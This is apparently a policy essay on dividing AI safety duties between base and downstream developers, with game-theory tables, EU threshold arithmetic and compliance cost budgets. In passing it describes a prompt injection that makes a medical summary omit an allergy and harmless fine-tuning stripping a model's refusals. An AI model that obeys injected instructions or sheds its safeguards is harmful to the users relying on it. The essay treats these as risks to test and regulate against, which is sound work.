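Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study how a duty on one company changes what the other does. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. It has two players, a base developer and a downstream developer, who move in this order:

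1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the base model, the finished product or both.
2. The base developer decides how safe to make its model.
3. The downstream developer decides how much safety to add.
4. The companies sell the product and share the revenue in fixed proportions.

Either company can also withdraw, and then both earn nothing. The full version of the game includes performance as well as safety, but a version with safety alone is enough to show the main result. Let b be the safety of the base model and s the safety of the finished product. The two profits are

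$$U_{\text{base}}=\delta\,r\,s-c_0\,b^2,\qquad U_{\text{down}}=(1-\delta)\,r\,s-c_1\,(s-b)^2 .$$

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ (delta) is the base developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. Because the costs are quadratic, each improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all $1 million and the companies split the revenue equally. Whatever the base developer has done, the downstream developer adds safety until the next improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens after it has added 0.25. The base developer can predict this and, by the same reasoning, also adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

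The table shows how this changes under different rules. Laufer and colleagues work through the cases with no rule and with minimums for both companies, and the other rows come from their formulas.

| Rule | Safety of base model | Safety of finished product | Base developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
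| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | $414,000 | $0 |
| Base model must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | $125,000 | $312,500 |
| Base model must reach 0.5 and product 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Requiring the product to reach 0.4 makes it less safe, since it would have reached 0.5 without the rule. The rule lets the base developer stop its own safety work without the product's safety falling to 0.25, because the downstream developer has to bring it up to 0.4 and still makes a small profit by doing so. The base developer saves $62,500 and loses only $50,000 in revenue, so it gains $12,500. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. The suppliers could then relax their own checks.

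In this example, safety falls only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the base developer would lose more revenue than it saved by dropping to the minimum, so it carries on as before. Lawmakers could easily choose a minimum between those two values. CSIS found that the state AI bills that passed were mostly modest and mirrored industry practice, and a minimum slightly below what companies already achieve is the kind that reduces safety. Weak minimums for both companies can also reduce safety.

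A strict rule on the downstream developer alone produces a safe product, but the base developer takes all the profit and does just enough safety work to keep the downstream developer from withdrawing.

Strict minimums for both companies produce an equally safe product, and both earn more than they would with no rule. Without a rule, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. A voluntary agreement to do more would fail because, once the base developer had raised its model's safety to 0.5, the downstream developer could add only 0.25 and earn $312,500 instead of $250,000. The base developer expects this and won't invest unless a law makes the agreement enforceable.

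Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this safety-only game where both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the downstream developer lowers safety. This holds even if the companies can bargain over their shares.

### How well the model fits AI companies

In the model, customers pay more for a safer product, an assumption that is sometimes doubtful. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of Ford, which promoted safety in 1956 and offered seat belts for an extra $9 but gained no competitive edge. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it voluntarily, so a weak rule could not reduce voluntary investment. Backfiring is therefore a bigger worry for prompt injection, which customers have reason to care about, than for jailbreaks that endanger strangers.

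Laufer and colleagues also assume one company at each stage. They do illustrate a case with three downstream developers in different fields, where a rule on those developers still lowers safety, but they leave competition between companies for later research. Competition could matter a great deal, because a base developer that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival, particularly customers in countries without the rule. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Alibaba is unlikely to redesign Qwen just because one government has regulated a few of the companies using it.

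The developer of a free open-weight model may also earn nothing from the products that others build. In the theoretical model, fewer rules backfire when the base developer's share of revenue is small. But a small share also gives that developer little commercial reason to invest in safety, so downstream developers may start with a model that is weak on safety, whatever the law requires of them.

In the game, safety can only rise as the product moves down the chain, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can reduce it. This is the most serious gap for defensive fine-tuning, because if the pharmacy's fine-tuning removes most of its supplier's safety training, a minimum for the base model achieves much less than the table suggests. The regulator in the game can also see exactly how safe each product is, while a real examiner has only an imperfect robustness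 test.

The game is therefore weak evidence of how much any real rule would change safety, and Laufer writes that it doesn't measure the effect of existing laws. It is much better evidence that lawmakers should consider how each company would respond to a duty on the other. It also supports putting some duty on both companies, and that argument is stronger when fine-tuning can undo earlier safety work.

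### The EU's one-third rule

The EU gives the main duties for general-purpose models to the company that provides the model. A downstream developer becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission generally presumes this when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). If the developer doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

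Suppose the pharmacy adapts a model with 70 billion parameters using 100,000 customer conversations of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the computation is

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(5\times10^{7})\approx 2\times10^{19}\ \text{operations.}$$

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 160,000 times the pharmacy's computation. The threshold is also very high when the base model's training computation is known. Full fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token as the original training, so to reach the threshold the pharmacy would need about a third as many tokens as the base developer used, or 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. Yet the pharmacy's 50 million tokens could easily be enough to weaken the model's refusals, since 100 harmless examples did so in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

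A company that crosses the threshold wouldn't always have to run a robustness test either. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that for an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy for its own changes. The full safety duties apply only if the original model carries systemic risk.

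The Commission has a sensible reason for setting a high threshold. PYMNTS quotes its guidelines as saying it is "not necessary for every modification" to turn a company into a provider, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the aim as finding changes substantial enough to need separate oversight. A low threshold could force thousands of shops and small software companies to write documents meant for makers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office could not examine 100,000 adaptations of Qwen.

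However, this may leave nobody required to test the weights that customers use. According to PPC Land, the base developer keeps its duties for the model, and the company that builds a product takes on the duties for AI systems. But the base developer tested the weights before the pharmacy changed them, and the Act's robustness requirement for systems covers only high-risk ones, which a shop's chatbot probably isn't.

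Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes an earlier draft with a threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is still roughly 150 times the computation in the pharmacy's fine-tuning. A threshold low enough to cover every adaptation that weakens safety would cover practically every adaptation, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to the damage to safety.

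The Commission could use the broader test in its guidelines, under which anyone who significantly changes a model's systemic risk may count as a provider. Removing the refusals from a model that could help build a biological weapon would arguably be such a change, even if it took little computation. But the Commission decides case by case, so a company would have trouble predicting the result.

A clearer alternative is to require a short safety test before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant refused every harmful request before fine-tuning and now complies with 52% of them. If the pharmacy tries 20 randomly chosen harmful requests, the chance that the assistant refuses them all is 0.48²⁰, or less than one in a million. A test this small wouldn't reveal a rise in compliance from 2% to 5%, but it would catch the much larger rise that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause.

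Regulators could also ask more of base developers. *SPQR* argues that safety training should have to withstand routine adaptation, because testing a model only at release is not enough. An examiner could fine-tune the model on a standard set of harmless examples and then attack it. This test would be easier to pass than a test of tamper resistance, in which the examiner retrains the model on harmful data. It would also cover the much more common case of a customer who means no harm.

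### Three supply chains

How lawmakers should divide the work depends on who holds the weights and which companies a government can compel.

| Adapted model | Who can train it | Who can test it | Whom the law can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, through the developer's own service | The base developer, using the customer's data | Both companies | Both companies |
| Open-weight model from a domestic developer | The base developer before release, the adapting company afterwards | Both can test the original, but often only the adapting company can test its own version | Both companies, but few of the individuals who share adaptations |
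| Chinese open-weight model, used by a US company | The Chinese developer before release, the US company afterwards | The US company or its hosting provider | The US company and any US hosting provider |

Laufer gives the example of a company that makes software to summarise doctors' notes and builds it on a closed model such as GPT or Claude. If the company fine-tunes the model through the developer's service, it supplies the training examples but never holds the weights. A law requiring this company to do adversarial fine-tuning would place the duty on the party that can't control the training procedure.

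The base developer can mix safety examples into the customer's data and limit how much fine-tuning changes the start of each answer, as Qi and colleagues did. It can also repeat its jailbreak tests before making the adapted model available, without reading any patient's notes. The software company should test for dangers specific to its product, such as whether a hidden instruction in a referral letter can make the summary leave out an allergy. According to Fast Company Middle East, the base developer can't foresee every clinical use, while the software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model.

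**A domestic open-weight model.** If the pharmacy downloads Google's Gemma and adapts it on its own machines, Google may never know the new version exists. Google can still make Gemma's safety behaviour more durable before release. It could also publish safety examples for customers to mix into their own data, along with a short test and Gemma's original scores on it. The pharmacy could then notice a loss of safety and often repair it.

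A regulator can find Google and the pharmacy, but not every hobbyist who shares an add-on under a false name. For those add-ons, it might be better to put the duty on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The site could run a basic test on its most downloaded models and label the results, though it couldn't stop people from sharing files elsewhere.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes the report's three main examples. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models. Price is a large part of the appeal, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a paid connection. Airbnb also told the committees that open-weight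 models gave it "full flexibility". With that flexibility, a company can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident.

A model's safety behaviour may be weak even before a company fine-tunes it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in tests by the US government's CAISI, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A US company that builds on such a model may therefore have to add protection the model never had, as well as repair any damage from its own fine-tuning.

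American law can't easily make Moonshot do this work. China's own standard covers services for the Chinese public, and much of what it tests is political. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairs want Chinese models kept out of government systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. These measures would limit where companies use the models but wouldn't make them safer elsewhere. An analyst quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* says a complete ban might violate the First Amendment because the models are freely available online.

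The American companies are much easier to reach. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything the model reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted, and uses several overlapping safeguards. It also checks that model files haven't been altered, which protects against tampering after publication but doesn't show that the original model was safe. According to Outlook India, Airbnb runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. Those providers could test each model once on behalf of many customers.

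If a model's developer is outside the US government's reach, a law could give the duties that developer would have had to any US company that builds on the model. Anysphere can probably meet them, since it already trains models. Many smaller companies could not, and would have to choose another model or buy one that a larger company had already repaired. This would also put some pressure on Moonshot, because a weak model would become more expensive to use in the United States. The law is less likely to backfire in the way Laufer and colleagues describe, because Moonshot has customers worldwide and is unlikely to cut its safety work in response to an American rule.

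### Dividing the duty

The proposal places the same duty on everyone who changes the weights, which is too much for the pharmacy and does nothing to keep the base model safe after fine-tuning. Base developers should have to fine-tune the model defensively, attack it before release, and test it again after a standard round of harmless fine-tuning. A company that offers an adapted model to the public should have to run a short before-and-after test, check for the harms its own product could cause, and fix any serious loss of safety. If the base developer's service does the fine-tuning, the base developer should run the general part of that test.

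If the duty is divided this way, Premise 5 is true for closed models and mostly true for open-weight models when the law can reach both companies. It is only partly true for foreign open-weight models, because the company that inherits the duty may lack the skill to meet it. It is false for anonymous individuals who share adaptations.

The minimum standard for base developers would need careful testing before it became law. If current models lose their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, a strict standard could keep nearly all open-weight models off the market. But a standard that every developer already meets would add little protection, and if the standard for finished products were equally weak, base developers could leave more of the work to companies like the pharmacy.

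## What a requirement would cost smaller developers

Premise 6 is that the cost of a requirement is proportionate to the harm it avoids. The money is trivial for a large company. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) puts the cost of a good set of pre-release evaluations at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. The same sum is nearly 12% of a smaller company's $2 million development budget.

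Wilson acknowledges that the estimate is rough, and it covers only testing. A company that has to train its model defensively also pays for attack data, computing and staff time, and it may have to delay its launch.

### Where the money goes

The cost of computing grows with the size of the model, but it is very small for a company that only adapts an existing one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, or $1 for every 10¹⁸. At that rate, the pharmacy's fine-tuning run of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations would cost about $20. Even if the search for attacks made the run 11 times as expensive, it would cost about $220.

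The cost of attack data depends more on how many kinds of harm the developer has to cover than on the model's size. A small company can start with free public collections and use a second model to generate variations, but someone still has to check the examples and write safe responses.

Expert testers are expensive, and a small model needs nearly as many of them as a large one. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the policy non-profit The Future Society, assumed that evaluating a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would take five extra staff three months, or €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. It also assumed that the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training computation.

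Automated tests are cheaper, but they can still cost thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running an AI agent once through a set of software engineering tasks costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites researchers who spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 on long documents. These tests measure ability, but a prompt injection test also has to run an agent through many steps, and it should allow several attempts at each attack. Continuous testing can take up 10% to 15% of a company's budget for running models, according to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026).

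Outside assessment costs more for larger models. The Future Society expected an external evaluation to cost €101,162 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €410,201 for one trained with 10²⁶, assuming a mature market that did not yet exist. Cost probably also depends on how deeply the assessor looks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. At the higher levels, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company as well as its models. A small firm's assessment should need much less access and a much narrower scope.

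Documentation is almost entirely a fixed cost. The Future Society allowed €360,000 for it regardless of the model's size, mostly for a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its own work. Software can help with the paperwork. *PASTA* (2026) lists compliance products that cost from $799 a month to $170,000 a year.

The cost of delaying a release is hard to estimate. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of the largest models, and a young company may have little income in that time. Updates can multiply all these costs, because the proposal applies again whenever the weights change.

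### A start-up that adapts an open-weight model

Suppose a start-up with 12 staff and a $2 million development budget adapts an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to make shop assistants, including the pharmacy's. The budget for its first release makes these assumptions:

- A staff day costs $600, and a day of an outside specialist's time costs $1,500.
- The start-up rents computing at $2 for every 10¹⁸ operations, double the rate for giant training runs.
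- It uses 20 million tokens for defensive fine-tuning, with ten search steps before each update.
- The base developer has published its own test results, so the start-up tests only for harms specific to its product and for any loss of safety.
- The product will earn a gross profit of $10,000 a week, and the requirement delays its launch by four weeks. Staff have other useful work to do in the meantime.

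One training run takes

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(2\times10^{7})\times 11\approx 9.2\times10^{19}\ \text{operations,}$$

which costs about $185. The budget allows $5,000 so that the start-up can repeat the run, make mistakes and leave rented machines idle.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | 10 staff days, and $2,000 for a model that writes attacks | $8,000 |
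| Defensive fine-tuning | 20 staff days, and $5,000 for computing | $17,000 |
| Expert testing | 10 specialist days, and $5,000 for automated tests | $20,000 |
| Outside assessment | 10 specialist days | $15,000 |
| Documentation | 15 staff days, and a year of software at $800 a month | $18,600 |
| Delay | 4 weeks at $10,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | **$118,600** |

The total cost is 5.9% of the development budget. Fine-tuning and its attack data account for only $25,000 of that cost, so a rule that required only testing would still impose most of it. The proposal does not require an outside assessment, but a rule that set a pass mark probably would.

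Updates can affect the total cost more than any item in the table. Suppose a full repeat costs $50,000: $4,000 for attack data, $8,000 for training, $20,000 for testers, $15,000 for the assessor and $3,000 for documents. Delay adds no cost because customers can keep using the old version. If the start-up changes its weights every month, the 11 releases after the first would cost $550,000, bringing the year's total to $668,600, a third of the development budget. If minor updates need only a short before-and-after test, with two staff days and $500 of computing, the 11 updates would cost $18,700 and the year's total would be $137,300, or 6.9% of the budget.

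### A small firm that trains its own model

Now suppose a firm with a $10 million development budget trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10²³ operations and costs $1.2 million at the start-up's rate for computing. Staff and specialists also cost the same as before, but the firm has no base developer's evidence to rely on. The other assumptions are:

- Defensive fine-tuning uses 500 million tokens. One run with ten search steps costs about $1,300, and the firm sets aside $50,000 for repeated runs and for training a separate attacker.
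- The firm's own tests cost as much as Wilson's full set of evaluations.
- The outside assessment costs $110,000, close to The Future Society's lowest estimate.
- The launch comes six weeks later, and each week would have brought in a gross profit of $40,000.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | 100 staff days, and $40,000 for models that write and grade attacks | $100,000 |
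| Defensive fine-tuning | 150 staff days, and $50,000 for computing | $140,000 |
| Expert testing | Wilson's estimate | $235,000 |
| Outside assessment | One external evaluation | $110,000 |
| Documentation | 100 staff days, and $36,000 for a year of software | $96,000 |
| Delay | 6 weeks at $40,000 | $240,000 |
| **Total** | | **$921,000** |

The first round costs 9.2% of the firm's budget. If the firm releases three updates in the year and repeats the full round for each, at half the first round's cost excluding delay, the total rises to about $1.94 million, or 19% of the budget. If it instead runs a $25,000 test on each update, the total is $996,000, or 10%.

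Both budgets probably overstate the cost a law would add, because a sensible company would do some of this work anyway. The totals depend most on the figures for delay and expert time. For example, if the start-up could finish its tests while still building the rest of the product, its first release would cost $78,600 instead of $118,600.

### Whether fixed costs favour large companies

A fixed cost can favour larger developers. According to The Future Society's figures, total investment rises about 33-fold, from €61 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to €1,993 million for one trained with 10²⁶. The cost of compliance rises only from about €824,000 to €1.41 million, so its share of investment falls from 1.34% to 0.07%.

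The Future Society called these costs negligible, which is fair for the companies it studied, but the smallest of them was investing €61 million. A company with €2 million would spend 41% of it on the same compliance work. The Future Society also based its estimate on a draft of the AI Act that was stricter than the final version, and it left out safety fine-tuning on the grounds that developers already did it.

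The best evidence from a comparable law concerns the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies which found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% and that companies stored 26% less data. Overall production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, since data is a small part of what most companies spend. But small firms bore most of the burden, and large ones gained as the market became more concentrated. The size of the effect may differ for AI developers, because the GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data. A requirement would probably still be harder on small developers, since a ten-person company needs much the same procedures as a thousand-person one.

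Most cost figures for the AI Act itself are predictions. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites estimates of €7,500 for assessing one AI system and up to 17% of a project's total expense. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate as high as €400,000 for some types of system. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats its earlier estimate of about €10,000 for a high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases, but says that no reliable calculations existed because most of the rules did not yet apply.

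These figures differ so much partly because the Commission's €10,000 is for companies that already follow standard business procedures. A company without a quality management system might pay €330,000 to set one up, and start-ups are much more likely to lack one. The Commission's figure therefore probably understates the cost to start-ups.

Many small companies would pay nothing. Ireland's Department of Enterprise's *SME Test AI Act* notes the European Commission's finding that the EU AI Act would not affect most small and medium-sized companies, since its main duties cover only high-risk uses. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the burden on start-ups and smaller companies disproportionate. The association, as an industry body, has an interest in saying so, but both claims can be true, because a rule can leave most small firms unaffected and still be very expensive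 for the few it covers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes research on AI standards that found a perception that start-ups face extra barriers to entering the market, though a perception is weaker evidence than a count of firms that left.

Wilson argues that testing would not cause market concentration, because the cost of training already keeps small companies out. This is convincing for companies that want to compete with GPT or Claude, but not for start-ups that adapt open-weight models. Their training costs almost nothing, so the price of testing could decide whether they enter the market. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, accept that some small start-ups might not launch a product if they had to undergo even a basic audit.

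A shortage of assessors could do more damage than their fees. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a new laboratory could run out of money while waiting for an appointment. An extra 13-week wait would cost the start-up $130,000 in profit, more than its original compliance budget.

A law that required an outside assessment of every adapted model would amount to a ban on most of them, because there are too few people to do the assessments. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most capable models at specialist non-profits and government institutes. If 300 of them worked in teams of four and each team assessed one model a month, they could assess 900 models a year. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 derivatives.

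### Where to set the threshold

The simplest relief is to exempt companies below some threshold. Each measure that lawmakers might use leaves a different gap:

| Threshold | Whom it spares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Nearly all small developers | Dangerous models that took little computation, including adaptations |
| Capability | Developers of weak models, whatever their size | Abilities that the test leaves out or the model hides |
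| Revenue | Companies with few sales | Well-funded laboratories that don't yet earn much |
| Number of users | New and specialised products | Rare misuse with many victims, and downloads that nobody counts |

Computation is easy to measure before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that it also indicates which companies can afford scrutiny, since those that can pay for an enormous training run can pay for scrutiny too. But better algorithms and data let developers build equally capable models with less computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore suggests using computation only as an initial filter. It describes setting the threshold below the level of the leading models as the most cautious choice, but says this may burden companies unnecessarily.

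David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made that complaint on 30 November about a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the leading models and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage. At $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations, a training run at the threshold costs about $10 million, so Wilson's set of tests would add about 2%. Computing has probably become cheaper since that price was calculated, which would make the share larger. It's a real cost, but the companies paying it would not be tiny. Anthropic's June framework also pairs this threshold with a minimum for revenue or research spending, which would exempt most of those companies.

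Legislators have repeatedly narrowed their bills to protect start-ups. The California State Assembly added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 for that reason. After further opposition, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a later Assembly analysis. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the heavier duties cover only five to eight companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither California's law nor New York's applies to small developers.

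An all-or-nothing threshold creates a sudden jump in costs for a company that grows past it, so some laws have tiers. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a basic report and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a full safety framework and register with the state. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require annual audits for large developers. It would require continuous assessment by licensed organisations only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

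Capability is the closest measure of possible harm, but someone has to pay for the test that decides whether a company is exempt. A short screening test would keep this affordable. It should check for specific dangers as well as general ability because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a specialised model can be dangerous in one field despite a poor general score. They also suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions to harmless companies that fall under the requirement because of a threshold.

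The number of users is a useful guide to how much everyday harm a model could do. A shop's AI assistant with 50 users will disclose fatal doses less often than one with 5 million. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk from weapons, because one user can be enough. A company also doesn't know how many users a model will have until after release.

### Help that keeps the duty in place

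Instead of exempting companies, governments can also make the work cheaper. Lighter reporting is the easiest change, but it saves little. When the Commission proposed simpler documentation for slightly larger companies, with up to 750 staff and €150 million in turnover, it expected each to save about €2,000 per high-risk system. Halving documentation costs in the start-up's budget would save $9,300, less than 0.5% of its development spending. Lighter reporting also adds little risk as long as the company still runs the tests and keeps the results.

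Shared attack data would save more. If a public body maintained and supplied a collection of attacks, safe responses and harmless questions, the start-up could avoid perhaps half of its $8,000 for data and some of its testing costs. The small firm that trains its own model would save much more, because it has to cover the same general harms as every other base developer. But models trained on the same collection may share the same weaknesses, and attackers can read the collection too. The public body should therefore publish the training attacks and keep a separate set private for the test.

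It could also run the test. Expert testing and outside assessment for 1,000 start-ups like this one would cost $35 million a year. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. A small levy on large developers could cover the cost, so taxpayers wouldn't have to subsidise commercial products. But start-ups could face a long queue, which may be worse for them than a fee.

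The AI Act already promises small companies some help. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists training, standard templates, a channel for questions, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out a system under a regulator's supervision. These should reduce legal fees and confusion, but they don't provide people to test the model by attacking it.

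Letting the start-up rely on the base developer's evidence saves the most money. Without that evidence, the start-up might need Wilson's full set of evaluations instead of its $35,000 of testing and assessment, which would raise the cost of its first release to $318,600, or 16% of its budget. Relying on it works only if base developers also have a duty and the start-up still runs the short before-and-after test, because harmless fine-tuning can remove the original protection.

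Later deadlines for small companies would leave time for assessors to train and for prices to fall. They also make sense when technical standards are late. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost 34% more without standards, based on a survey of companies that had volunteered to prepare early for the AI Act. Only 44 companies answered and nearly half were large, so the figure is very approximate. However, unsafe products could stay on sale in the meantime, and downloaded copies of open-weight models could stay in use even after the deadline.

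### What the EU's code of practice offers small firms

The drafters expected the code's safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers, so they weren't writing for ordinary start-ups, but they still made some allowances for size. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* says that simpler ways to comply should be available to small and medium-sized companies, and to slightly larger ones with up to 750 staff. Both groups may include less detail in the report they send to the AI Office, where their size makes this necessary. They can have one board member oversee the risks instead of a committee. They may also ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators and giving them access, but the Office doesn't have to provide it.

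None of these provisions lets a small company skip the tests or release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. This is sensible, because a company with few employees can have a very powerful model. A laboratory with 300 staff, wealthy investors and little revenue could qualify for the provisions.

Another provision is open to companies of any size but could help small ones most. A company that has searched early for a qualified outside evaluator and found none can go ahead without one, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account. This protects firms that busy evaluators turn away.

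A company can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. The company has to know the older model well enough to have assessed it fully, so having the weights of somebody else's model isn't enough. A small firm could use this provision for minor updates to its own models, but to use it for an adaptation of another developer's model, the firm would need that developer to share much more than most do.

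### When a small firm's model is dangerous

Exempting small developers is risky because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on how many people the company employs. A dozen people can fine-tune a capable open-weight model on virology papers and put it online, where it could help someone make a pathogen. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recognises that small organisations struggle to obtain independent audits and recommends proportionate duties, but it argues that minimum protections for fundamental rights should not give way merely because they are expensive.

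Supporters of exemptions can correctly reply that small firms usually have weaker models and fewer users, which is a good reason to require less of the pharmacy's supplier than of Google. But it doesn't justify exempting the virology model, because an attacker who can choose among small firms' models will pick a dangerous one.

They can also argue that a company adapting a public model adds little danger, since a criminal could download the original. This is persuasive when the adaptation only weakens the model's refusals, which a skilled person could remove anyway, but much less so when the company adds dangerous knowledge, connects the model to new tools or gives it to people who couldn't have run the original themselves.

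A third reply is that courts can still make an exempt company pay for the harm it causes. But a start-up with $2 million can't pay $10 million in damages, and it may have closed by the time the case ends. Small companies therefore have less to lose from a disaster than large ones, which is a reason to keep some requirements for them before release.

Small companies should be exempt from the expensive parts of the requirement but not the cheap ones. The start-up's short test costs $1,700 and would catch a serious loss of safety after fine-tuning. A company whose model could help with a biological weapon should face the full requirement whatever its size. If it can't afford to test its safeguards, it shouldn't release the model publicly.

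### Whether the cost is proportionate

Suppose, as before, that an incident involving the pharmacy's assistant would cost the victims $10 million. The start-up spends $137,300 in a year if minor updates need only the short test. Over-refusal adds another $36,500 if the 50 customers a day whom the assistant wrongly turns away all phone the shop instead, at a cost of $2 per call. The requirement is then worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of an incident by at least about 1.7 percentage points. The earlier example assumed a cut from 5% to 2%, which would be enough.

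If the start-up repeats the full process every month, it spends $668,600 before counting over-refusal. Even eliminating the 5% chance of harm would prevent only $500,000 in expected harm, so the requirement would cost more than it saves.

The small firm that trains its own model spends $996,000 in a year, but its defensive fine-tuning can protect every product that other companies build on the model. If the fine-tuning cut expected harm by $300,000 in each product, four products would justify the expense, provided the companies building them kept the protection intact.

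Premise 6 is therefore false for the proposal as worded, which imposes the same duties on every company whenever it changes a model's weights. The premise is plausible for a version that puts the full duty on base developers and anyone with a dangerous model, and lets other companies rely on the base developer's evidence, with only a short test required when they update. The benefit is uncertain because nobody has measured well how much harm the training prevents once a company already has good filters.
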